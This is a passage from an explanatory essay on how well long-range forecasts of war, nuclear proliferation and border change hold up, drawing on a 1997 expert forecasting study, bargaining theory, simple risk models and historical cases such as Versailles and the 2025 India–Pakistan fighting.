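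The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether part of a country would break away, or whether the border between two countries would move through force or negotiation. Nine of the changes happened within 25 years, a base rate of 23%. They included the secession of South Sudan and changes to the borders between Armenia and Azerbaijan, Russia and Georgia, and Russia and Ukraine. The published forecasts are averages over many questions, so the probability the group gave to a change in the Russia–Ukraine border isn't known. The average 25-year forecast for the nine changes was 41% among generalists and 37% among specialists. For the changes that didn't happen, it was 14% in both groups.

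The researchers compared these forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, giving every question 0%. The other gave each question the base rate for its topic and horizon. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the frequencies the researchers observed in 2022, which nobody could have known in 1997.

| Topic and horizon | Base rate | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
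|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last four columns are Brier scores, so lower is better. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists and the generalists scored better than either rule on both topics. On proliferation, the specialists' score at 25 years was half that of the base-rate rule. On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists at any horizon.

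### What the specialists knew

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, also reports the AUC for each horizon. On proliferation, the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups. That is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the advantage over guessing shrank by almost a third.

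Another way to judge the forecasts is to treat any probability above 50% as a warning and roughly estimate precision and recall from the paper's counts, pooled over the three horizons.

| Forecasters | Warnings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists on proliferation | 66 | 77% | 68% |
| Generalists on proliferation | 83 | 55% | 29% |
| Everyone on borders | 225 | 74% | 30% |

When forecasters gave a border change more than a 50% chance, it happened about three times out of four, so these warnings were as reliable as those from the proliferation specialists. But they gave a chance of 50% or less to about 70% of the border changes that happened.

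The forecasts for particular countries show where the specialists gained their advantage. At 25 years, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 71% to 75%, while the generalists gave them 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities than the generalists to most of the countries that never built a bomb, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%) and Iraq (37% against 49%).

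One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The exceptions were South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism was stronger than the threat of sanctions. The forecaster expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. The forecaster was least sure about the Middle East, but thought Israel and the United States were watching it and would make building a bomb difficult. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Judging by the pattern of forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues think most of the specialists reasoned this way and few outsiders did.

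Poast suggests that outsiders miss important technical facts about proliferation and overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Understanding border disputes takes less technical knowledge, so specialists have less of an advantage there. The political scientist Daniel Treisman explains the difference by arguing that the causes of proliferation are more regular than those of border change.

### Why the scores get worse with time

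Every forecaster and rule in the table had a worse Brier score at 25 years than at 5. Much of the difference comes from the base rate rather than from a loss of foresight.

Always forecasting the true base rate *b* gives an expected score of *b*(1−*b*), which gets worse as *b* rises towards 50%. A longer horizon raises the base rate, so the expected score gets worse even for someone whose knowledge hasn't changed. For border changes, the base rate rose from 10% at 5 years to 23% at 25 years. The score from forecasting the base rate worsened from 0.09 to 0.17, and the forecasters' score worsened by almost the same amount, from 0.06 to 0.15.

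A fairer measure is how far the forecasters beat the base-rate rule at each horizon. On borders, their score was about a third lower than the rule's at 5 years and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On proliferation, the specialists merely equalled the rule at 5 years, when only one of the 42 questions had a "yes" answer and there was almost nothing to foresee. They beat it by about two-thirds at 10 years and half at 25. Their skill therefore showed up only once there had been time for something to happen. (These figures use rounded scores, so they are approximate.)

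Tetlock and colleagues also estimated that the forecasters' Brier scores worsened by 0.002 with each extra year for proliferation and by 0.005 for borders. The base rate can't explain why accuracy fell faster on borders, because the score of the base-rate rule worsened by about 0.08 on both topics between 5 and 25 years.

### How far to trust the result

There were very few events. Five cases of proliferation came from three countries, and two of those, India and Pakistan, tested their weapons within weeks of each other in May 1998. Pakistan was responding to India, so anyone who foresaw one test was likely to foresee the other. If the tests had come a year or two later, they would have fallen outside the ten years that began in 1988, and none of the ten-year forecasts from that year would have had a "yes" answer. The nine border changes also overlap, since seven involved Ethiopia, Russia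 or Serbia.

The researchers' statistical tests don't fully account for the overlap between horizons. They treated each country at each horizon as a separate observation, so 42 questions about proliferation became 126. But a country that tests a bomb within 5 years has also done so within 10 and 25. The evidence that specialists beat generalists is therefore weaker than the reported *p*-values suggest, although the gap was large and appeared at all three horizons.

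Another problem was the scale. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 points, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to 0 than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it means the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, which is the range that matters for many wars. Someone who put the risk of war between India and China at 0.5% a year would have had to answer 0% for 5 years, 0% for 10 years and 10% for 25.

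The researchers also admit that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history. They wanted topics where things change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, and they left out obvious non-candidates such as Iceland. The results can't show how well people would forecast something that changes quickly, such as who will govern a country in 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the specialists did well only because they ruled out countries that any newspaper reader would have ruled out. They kept only the hard cases, and the specialists were still more accurate. One version of the test included only the three countries that did go nuclear, which proves little, because anyone who gave every country a high probability would pass. The specialists also did better when the researchers added Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, and this is more convincing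 because none of those four countries ended up with a bomb.

Of the countries that didn't build a nuclear weapon, Iran came closest. The specialists had given it an average 52% chance of building one within 25 years and the generalists 46%, so both groups lost points. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' advantage grew slightly because their forecast for Iran was higher. When they also assumed an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya acquired nuclear weapons, everyone's scores became much worse and the specialists' advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

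They also rescored the border forecasts under hypothetical outcomes. In one version, Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan each won independence, and in another the border between China and India counted as changed. The scores became somewhat worse, but the specialists still had no clear advantage.

#### Nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists averaged 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, and the other forecasters averaged 13% and 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, they would have done worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. Forecasters who give low probabilities to disasters score well as long as no disaster happens.

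Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different score for disasters, the *logarithmic score*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who said 10% gets a log score of 2.3 and one who said 1% gets 4.6, which is twice as bad. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.81 and 0.98. The log score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one.

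The two groups disagreed about the near future but gave similar chances of nuclear use over 100 years, 40% for the specialists and 42% for the others. The specialists' answers work out to about 0.5% a year over 10, 25 and 100 years, and slightly more over 50. The others' answers work out to 1.4% a year over the first decade but only 0.5% a year over the century. The others may have had a reason to expect the danger to fade, but people also tend to adjust their estimates too little as the horizon grows.

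#### Did the forecasters add up risks correctly?

The proliferation and border forecasts show the same tendency. If someone gives an event a 20% chance within 5 years, and the annual risk stays the same, the chance should be 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's later forecasts with the values implied by their 5-year forecast. The later forecasts were closer to these values than to the results of simple addition, but they differed from the implied values by an average of 8 percentage points. Most people whose 5-year forecast was 10% or more gave later forecasts that were too low to be consistent with it.

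The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate. This doesn't prove that better arithmetic made them more accurate, since knowing the subject well could explain both their arithmetic and their accuracy. The risk also needn't stay the same from year to year. Someone who thinks a country will either build a bomb soon or give up should expect most of the risk to come early.

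#### Beyond 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the Brier scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. On their curve, the border forecasts become as bad as saying 50% every time just after 50 years, while the proliferation specialists' forecasts are still comfortably better than that after 100 years.

These projections deserve little weight. Each curve is based on only three horizons. The formula also starts at 0 and rises towards 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, so it must pass 0.25 eventually, whatever the data. A sensible forecaster who knew nothing about individual cases would forecast the base rate and expect to score no worse than 0.25.

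The researchers also averaged the answers of randomly drawn groups of forecasters. On every topic and at every horizon, a large enough group beat both the typical individual and the base-rate rule, and the gain was largest at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, a more complex method that gave extra weight to information only some forecasters had was slightly more accurate than a plain average. At 25 years the plain average was slightly better, perhaps because the forecasters' disagreements were mostly random error. A plain average is therefore probably the better way to combine several people's 25-year forecasts.

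It will be years before newer long-range forecasts can be checked. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated short-run and long-run threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, and four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. Tetlock and colleagues have suggested repeating their study with forecasts from 2024 to 2049.

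### Forecasts of military technology

Forecasts of future weapons are a useful comparison because some systems take 20 years or more to develop, so armies have to look that far ahead. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists gave each forecast full, partial or no credit depending on whether the technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a finished and tested system.

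The average forecast scored 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, scored 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, scored 0.65. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than half for other fields. According to that study, the steady improvement and falling cost of computers was already visible in 1967. If so, these forecasters, like the proliferation specialists, did well because they knew which process to watch and that process continued.

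The score of 0.76 measures something different from the border forecasts' results, so it doesn't show that these forecasts were much more accurate. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, and they removed qualifications, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". The forecasts had no probabilities and the study had no baseline, two of the problems Muehlhauser described. The results were also published two years before the forecasts' deadline. In the terms used for warnings of war, the study estimates precision but not recall, because it didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti consider such misses as serious as false predictions.

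Some of the 81 forecasts also contradict each other. One said that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft, and another said that aircraft would carry lasers capable of destroying other aircraft. A similar pair concerned electromagnetic guns. Because the set included both sides, at least one forecast in each pair was likely to be right.

The definition of success matters as much for technology forecasts as it does for forecasts of war. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts with horizons of 11 years or more succeeded. But in that study a technology had to arrive within 30% of the horizon's length from the predicted year, which is six years either side for a forecast made 20 years ahead. In Kott and Perconti's study, it could arrive at any time before the deadline. Predicting that something will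 exist by 2020 is much easier than predicting the year it will appear, just as predicting that two rivals will fight by 2050 is easier than predicting when.

In their assessment, Kott and Perconti didn't require that an army had used a technology in battle, because that depends on whether a war happens, and they thought technology and politics should be forecast separately. Their results support planning 20 years ahead for the weapons a future enemy might have, but they don't show that anyone can foresee who that enemy will be.

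## Why near-term shocks make distant forecasts unreliable

In October 2019 Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, won the Nobel Peace Prize, mainly for ending a long stand-off with Eritrea, and forecasters had reason to expect a calmer country. In 2020 the government postponed a national election because of the pandemic, the northern region of Tigray held its own vote anyway, and in November Abiy sent the army into Tigray. The war that followed was one of the deadliest of the century so far. A careful observer in 2019 could have seen that Tigray's leaders had already fallen out with Abiy, but could not have foreseen the pandemic that helped turn the quarrel into a war.

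Sceptics of long-range forecasting think that surprises like this make all distant forecasts less reliable, especially those that look furthest ahead. If they are right, this would explain why the border forecasts made in 1997 had lost most of their advantage over the base-rate rule after 25 years.

### The argument in steps

1. Today's information describes the present state of a rivalry, such as who governs each country and how hostile they are.
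2. Shocks, such as a coup, an assassination or a financial crash, change that state, and forecasters can't foresee most of them.
3. The risk of war in a later year depends on the state of the rivalry in that year.
4. Today's information therefore tells a forecaster less and less about later years.

Sceptics often compare politics to the weather. Tetlock and colleagues cite the meteorologists' finding that tiny errors in the starting data throw a simulation badly off within weeks. Better measurement doesn't help much when errors grow like this. If an error doubles at regular intervals, cutting the starting error to a tenth delays the forecast's failure by only a little over three doublings. Nobody has measured a doubling time for politics, so the comparison is only suggestive. But even without this kind of error growth, ordinary random changes are enough to make information outdated.

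### A rivalry with two states

Suppose a rivalry is either calm or tense. Each year a calm rivalry has a 5% chance of turning tense, and a tense one has a 20% chance of turning calm. The risk of war is 5% in a tense year and 0.2% in a calm one.

If the rivalry is tense now, it has an 80% chance of being tense in a year. In two years the chance is 65%, which combines the chance that it stays tense both years (64%) with the chance that it calms down and then becomes tense again (1%). The chance keeps falling towards 20%, where moves into tension balance moves out of it. If the rivalry is calm now, the chance rises towards the same 20%. The gap between the two chances after *n* years is 0.75^*n*, so it shrinks by a quarter each year.

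| Years from now | Tense then, if tense now | Tense then, if calm now | War by then, if tense now | War by then, if calm now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 39% | 15% | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% | 20% | 9% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 34% | 23% |

After 25 years, knowing that the rivalry was once tense says nothing about whether it still is. The sceptics are right about that year. But the cumulative risk still differs by more than 10 percentage points, because a rivalry that starts tense has to get through several dangerous years first. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first decade. Over years 11 to 25 alone, the risk is 17% for the rivalry that began tense and 16% for the one that began calm. (The table ignores the fact that each year without war is itself evidence of calm. Allowing for this lowers the 25-year risks to 32% and 22%.)

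Present tension is a poor guide to which rivalries will fight decades from now. Suppose that 20 of 100 such rivalries are tense now and a forecaster knows which ones. The forecaster's AUC is 0.75 for the next year, 0.66 for the next 5 years and 0.54 for the next 25, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. By then most of the wars have come from rivalries that began calm, because there were four times as many of them and many have since become tense. The forecaster loses about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing between 5 and 25 years. The border forecasters of 1997 lost less than a third of theirs, so they probably relied on facts that last longer than tension does.

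Information about a rivalry's current state becomes outdated faster when that state changes more often. If the rivalry switched between calm and tension a quarter as often, it would have a 36% chance of being tense in 25 years if it were tense now, and a 16% chance if it were calm now. A 25-year forecast is therefore much more useful for a frozen conflict than for a relationship that changes with every election.

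The model also assumes that the forecaster knows how often the rivalry switches between calm and tension. If calm turned to tension in 10% of years rather than 5%, the 25-year risk for the rivalry that is tense now would be 41% instead of 34%. A mistake about one rate can therefore matter almost as much as a mistake about the present state. Shocks can also change the rates. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the causes of political instability change over time.

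### Triggers and small events

On 28 June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived a bomb attack in Sarajevo. Later that morning his driver took a wrong turn and stopped close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot him. The great powers were at war within five weeks. A forecaster in 1904 could have seen from the rival alliances that there was a substantial chance of a great-power war within 20 years, but could not have predicted the city, the month or the killer.

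Historians disagree about whether the war would have come without the murder. If some other incident would soon have started it, small events decided only the date, and the forecast from 1904 loses little accuracy. If the war depended on this one incident, small events decided whether it happened at all. Even then, a forecaster could estimate a reasonable probability of war from how often such crises arise and how often they end in war.

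### Bargaining with hidden information

War costs both sides lives and money, so two governments would do better to agree in advance on whatever settlement the war would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) finds two convincing explanations for why sensible leaders don't do this. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and has reason to bluff about them. A government may also be unable to commit itself to keeping the bargain. Fearon is less persuaded that wars happen because some prizes can't be divided, since governments can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere.

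The following example of how bluffing leads to war is Gartzke's, as corrected by Coletta and Gartzke, with one of the costs filled in. Suppose countries A and B both want something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A 20, so A can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. War would cost B anything from 0 to 50, and only B knows the figure. B gains by pretending its cost is low, so A has no reason to believe what B says about it. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war.

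If A demands 50, B always accepts, because fighting can't earn it more than 50. If A demands 65, B would keep only 35, so it fights whenever war would cost it less than 15. The chance of that is 15 in 50, or 30%. A's average result is 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30 = 54.5, which beats the safe 50, and no other demand does better. A rational government therefore knowingly accepts a 30% risk of war. An outsider who knows everything A knows can put the risk at 30% but can't predict whether war will happen.

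*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) predicts that researchers will become good at forecasting crises but do little better than chance at picking the crises that become wars. If two governments both know which has the better army, the weaker one will demand less, and the advantage will change the settlement instead of causing a war. Only what the governments don't know can lead them to fight, because they can't adjust their demands to account for it. Gartzke compares known advantages to a poker game in which each player is dealt the same hand every round. The players would soon learn each other's hands and have little reason to bet.

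Gartzke originally calculated that the chance of war in such a crisis was 50%, whatever the costs of fighting. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) showed in *Testing War in the Error Term* that the chance actually depends on A's own cost of fighting and the range of costs that B might face. In the example, it is 40% if war would cost A 10 and 20% if it would cost A 30. The correction weakens the severe conclusion, because it implies that some crises are more dangerous than others and that a forecaster who could measure the costs could tell which. Coletta and Gartzke doubt that researchers can measure the costs well enough to do this.

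Gartzke also assumes that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders tend to overrate their own armies, an outsider who knows this can forecast better than the leaders can. Spies can help too, since Gartzke accepts that someone with access to both sides' secrets might be able to predict a war.

This limit applies the day before a war just as much as 25 years before, so it can't explain why accuracy falls with the horizon. It matters less for long-range questions than for short-range ones. If a rivalry goes through three crises, each with a 30% chance of war, nobody can say which, if any, will lead to war, but the chance of at least one war is 66%.

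Wars caused by commitment problems may be easier to foresee. A declining power may attack a rising one because the rising one can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Shifts in economic and military power often take decades, so a forecaster can notice the danger early. Fearon treats commitment problems as one of the two main routes to war. Gartzke thinks such wars are rare, because they would be so long and costly that governments would try hard to avoid them.

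### Hidden discontent

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argues that revolutions are surprising because people hide their dislike of the government while the opposition looks weak. The government then seems secure even when most people want it gone. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can persuade a few people to speak out, which persuades others, until the government's support collapses.

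Imagine a town of ten people, each of whom will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. The numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. One person protests, and nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two others. Now suppose one of the people who needed two others becomes slightly angrier and needs only one. That person joins the first, the two of them bring in a third, and soon all ten are protesting. The two towns would look identical to a visitor the day before, and an opinion poll would probably miss the difference too, since people who hide their views from neighbours may also hide them from pollsters.

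After a revolution succeeds, people speak openly about how much they hated the old government, and the revolution looks inevitable. Kuran's theory therefore implies that the warning signs forecasters find in past revolutions may have become visible only because those revolutions succeeded.

In Kuran's theory, the facts that decide the outcome exist beforehand, and a perfectly informed observer could find them. Kurzman (2004) goes further in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, using evidence from the Iranian Revolution of 1979 to argue that confusion dominates the experience of revolution. People act mostly on their best guesses about what others will do, and those guesses can shift too fast for participants or observers to predict. If so, even a perfect survey of private opinion would be out of date within days.

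Such cascades are rare, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer simulations of what makes them more or less likely. Their rarity helps long-range forecasters, who can still count how often governments of a given type have fallen. Forecasters can't use the count to predict the year of a collapse, but hidden discontent doesn't invalidate it, because people also hid their views under the past governments it includes.

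### Reactions to the forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of war can change the chance of what it predicts. Suppose the risk of a war is 40% if nobody expects it, and that warnings bring in mediators, who lower the risk by three-quarters of the announced probability. If the forecaster announces 40%, the risk falls by 30 percentage points to 10%, so the forecast was too high. If the forecaster announces 10%, the risk falls only to 32.5%, so the forecast was too low. A forecast of about 23% is accurate, because announcing it lowers the risk to about 23%.

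Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because people respond to it. If the risk of conflict is 40% without mediation and 10% with it, and mediators act only on warnings of 30% or more, any forecast of 30% or more will be too high and any lower one too low. The forecaster would do better to give the risk both with and without mediation.

Governments' reactions to a warning can also raise the risk. Tetlock and colleagues point out that if nuclear deterrence is fragile, governments that recognise the danger might speed up their weapons programmes or support disarmament. Two forecasters who correctly judged deterrence to be fragile could therefore make opposite predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons. Distant forecasts are more exposed to this problem because governments have little time to respond to a warning over a few weeks, but over 25 years they can rearm, change allies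 or settle the dispute.

### When the long run is easier to foresee

Critics of the volatility argument think that some political outcomes can be forecast in the way that seasons can. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Stockholm on 14 March 2041, but July there will be warmer than January, because the errors that ruin a daily forecast cancel out over a season and the average depends on slow causes such as the tilt of the Earth. Poast notes that prediction is fairly easy at both extremes, such as a person's routine tomorrow and the movement of the continents over eons, but he finds it hard over the years and decades that matter to governments.

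Averages can be predictable even when individual cases are not, but they are less predictable when the same shocks affect many cases. Suppose 100 rivalries like the one in the table are all calm now, and each has a 23% chance of war within 25 years. If their shocks are independent, the number that go to war will very probably be between 15 and 31. But if one global event, such as the collapse of a great power, could put the chance for every rivalry at either 13% or 33%, the likely range widens to roughly 8 to 41. Adding more rivalries wouldn't make the forecast much more precise, because the same event would affect all of them.

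Another weakness of the comparison with climate is that a large war can change the conditions that make later wars likely, whereas a storm doesn't change the tilt of the Earth. The First World War destroyed four empires and left new, disputed borders. A forecaster who had worked out the average risk for Europe's great powers in 1910 would have had to redo the estimate for a different set of countries by 1920.

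Tetlock and colleagues report Daniel Treisman's view that the ease of long-range forecasting depends on "causal regularity", or how consistently an outcome follows from the same causes. Expertise helps most when regularity is moderate, because even amateurs forecast correctly when it is very high and nobody does when it is very low.

Treisman's main example is the effect of economic development on democracy, which is easier to see over decades than over a single year. *Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman, 2020), a review of the evidence, uses data since 1820 to compare dictatorships where income was $10,000 a person with those where it was $1,000. The table shows how much more likely the richer ones were to become democratic, by two of the five definitions he used. The "margin" is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

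| Period | At least minimally competitive elections | Margin | Liberal democracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 points | 1.5 | 1.4 points | 0.8 |
| 5 years | 10 points | 6 | 7 points | 4 |
| 10 years | 37 points | 12 | 13 points | 6 |
| 20 years | 69 points | 20 | 23 points | 13 |

A country's income is almost useless for predicting whether it will hold competitive elections in one year, but very useful for predicting whether it will in 20 years.

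Treisman's explanation is that development only makes a country ready for democracy, and something else has to trigger the change, such as an economic crisis or a military defeat that forces out the ruler. In his earlier research, any change of leader could trigger it, even one caused by the ruler's natural death. A trigger is unlikely in any given year but likely within ten years.

A hypothetical example shows why this favours the long run. Suppose a dictatorship has an 8% chance of a trigger each year, and that a trigger brings democracy 60% of the time in a rich country and 10% of the time in a poor one. The chance of democracy within a year is then 4.8% for the rich country and 0.8% for the poor one, so a forecaster who predicts no change for both will nearly always be right. Within 20 years, the chances rise to 63% and 15%. The forecaster still can't name the year or the trigger, but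 can say with some confidence which country is more likely to have become a democracy.

This is the same arithmetic as cumulative risk, and it shows that shocks don't always make forecasting harder. They erase the forecaster's initial information in the two-state rivalry, but in Treisman's account they reveal an existing difference between countries. The volatility argument is therefore stronger against forecasts that rest on something shocks change, such as a thaw between two leaders, than against those that rest on something that survives shocks, such as income.

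One reason for caution about Treisman's evidence is that his figures describe patterns in past data, which is easier than forecasting new cases. Another is that the relationship between income and democracy changed within the period he studied. Until the 1970s, oil-producing countries were about as democratic as others. Then oil prices soared, governments took control of the oil from foreign companies, and several dictatorships became very rich without becoming democratic. From 1973 the worldwide correlation became unstable, and in some years it disappeared, though it stays fairly strong if the big oil and gas producers are left out.

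Treisman argues that the Persian Gulf states became rich without modernising, since they have little industry, low levels of education for their income and relatively few women in work. That may well be right, but a forecaster in 1970 who relied on income would have had to know in advance that these states would grow rich this way. The oil shock changed the relationship the forecast depended on, which is a more serious problem than a change in one country's circumstances.

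### Keynes in 1919

In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), the economist John Maynard Keynes attacked the Treaty of Versailles. He wrote that it did nothing to make Germany and its defeated allies into good neighbours, and that "great privation and great risks to society have become unavoidable". Poast calls this perhaps the classic example of an accurate long-term prediction, since Germany was at war with Britain and France again 20 years later.

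Tetlock and colleagues distinguish the danger Keynes saw in 1919 from the events that followed. Even the shrewdest observer at the time couldn't have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or the appeasement that let Germany rebuild its strength in the 1930s, because both depended on so many chance events. They add that many critics of the treaty may later have supported appeasing Hitler. Someone could therefore be right about the danger in 1919 and still misjudge how to respond in 1938.

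Better information about the present might even have made a later forecast worse. By 1928 Germany had accepted its western borders and joined the League of Nations, and the Nazis won less than 3% of the vote that year. A forecaster who looked only at current events would have seen a calm country. Then the Depression came, and in July 1932 the Nazis won 37%. Keynes's older, vaguer warning was closer to the truth because it rested on a grievance that persisted in 1928, although most voters were not acting on it.

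Keynes's success is weak evidence that long-range forecasting works. He gave no date or probability, and "great risks to society" would have fitted many outcomes short of a world war. Poast warns that for every prediction this accurate, many others were badly wrong. Keynes could have made his forecast scorable by giving a probability that Germany would fight Britain or France by the end of 1944. His reasoning would have justified a higher probability than the base rate for three countries chosen at random.

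### Which questions survive

Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers who study a house on a hillside. The engineers can't say when the house will slide, but they can use the slope, the soil, the foundations and the severity of storms to estimate how fast the risk rises. An undiscovered fault line could still make that estimate wrong. Forecasters can likewise estimate how fast the risk of war rises, but not when a war will start.

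| Question asked now | What shocks do to it | What a forecaster can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Will these rivals go to war in 2051? | Nearly all of today's information about tension is out of date | The long-run yearly rate |
| Will they go to war by 2051? | The early years still depend on today's tension | A cumulative risk, raised or lowered for present conditions |
| Which incident will start the war? | The incident depends on people and events that nobody can foresee | Nothing useful |
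| How many of 100 rivalries will fight by 2051? | Independent shocks mostly cancel out, but shared ones don't | A range, wider than independent shocks would suggest |
| Which of the 100 are likeliest to fight? | Short-lived tensions fade, but lasting disputes remain | A ranking based on lasting disputes |

The volatility argument rules out long-range forecasts of an exact date or a named trigger, but it is much weaker against forecasts of cumulative risks and totals. People who say that long-range forecasts of war are impossible are usually thinking of dates and triggers. Calling a conflict "inevitable" often mistakes a high cumulative risk for certainty.

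A defence ministry choosing where to build a base for the next 30 years needs the cumulative risk, which it can estimate. To decide when to move troops there, it needs a dated warning and has to wait for short-range signals. A 25-year forecast also needs updating, because different years fall within short range each time someone asks again about "war by 2051". In the two-state example, a rivalry that is still at peace but tense in 2041 has a 20% risk of war over the following ten years, compared with 9% if it is calm, and a forecaster in 2026 couldn't have known which figure would apply.

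### Is the limit in the world or in the data?

Conflict forecasts may fail because researchers lack good data or because politics is partly random. Better data should reduce the first problem, but randomness would limit accuracy however much data researchers had. Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, raises this question and proposes research to separate the two explanations, because the answer affects what researchers should work on and what governments should expect.

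Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, argue that conflict is inherently difficult to predict because world history is so complex, and that the limited quality and availability of data make it harder still, according to the University of Konstanz's summary, *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*. They think prediction is possible, but only within a very limited scope. They also credit the field with substantial progress, so their argument doesn't mean that researchers should give up.

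Progress in forecasting supports the view that part of the problem lies in the data and models. PRIO's *Can We Predict Civil War?* presents evidence suggesting that researchers could already predict civil wars to some degree in 2009 and that models and data have improved since, but it calls it unreasonable to expect a model to catch every conflict. Vesco and colleagues found that models in their competition could predict changes in death tolls some months ahead better than a simple baseline, but they expect a limit on accuracy because conflicts are inherently uncertain.

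*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether poor forecasts are due to poor data. The researchers chose Colombia and Indonesia for their unusually detailed records. They combined two decades of local violent events with hundreds of yearly risk factors and tried several machine-learning methods to predict violence one year ahead. The models reliably found the places where violence was persistently high, but even with such detailed data they were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations. Other data might still help, such as what local commanders were planning, or records made more often than once a year.

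Theories of surprise also differ on whether better data could help. A rival government knows its own resolve and citizens know their own opinions, so in principle a spy could see through a bluff and an honest survey could reveal hidden discontent. But Kurzman's confused revolutionaries don't know what they will do next, so a survey couldn't reveal it.

Better intelligence might improve a forecast of next month, but it is less likely to improve one 25 years ahead, because most of the missing information doesn't exist yet. Some of the leaders whose resolve will decide a crisis in 2051 are still at school, and the issue they will bluff about may not have come up.

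## Telling foreseeable flashpoints from sudden crises

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a sudden crisis at a known flashpoint. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Indian tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and fired missiles across the border on 7 May, and for four days the two countries attacked each other's military bases. Anyone asked in 2000 to name two countries that might fight within 25 years would probably have started with India and Pakistan, which have fought over Kashmir since 1947. But the day before the killings, most forecasters would have given missile strikes within three weeks only a small chance.

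### Place, timing and form

"Was it foreseeable?" is easier to answer in three parts. Pick a date before the outbreak, then ask:

1. Could someone have named the place and the parties?
2. Could someone have said when the fighting would start, at least to within a few months?
3. Could someone have described its form and scale, meaning who would attack with what, for how long, and roughly how many people would die?

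The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was partly foreseeable on 1 January of that year. India had struck across the Line of Control in 2016 and 2019 after militants killed members of its security forces, so an observer could have expected another large attack to bring another strike, though probably not an exchange that reached so many bases.

A conflict can be both foreseeable and sudden, because "foreseeable" usually refers to its location and "sudden" to its timing. The location can be obvious for decades, while the timing may become visible only weeks ahead, if at all, so the label also depends on when the observer is judging.

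Evidence that a crisis was foreseeable has to come from before the crisis, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened. A dated, published list is much better evidence than an expert's recollection.

### What marks a flashpoint

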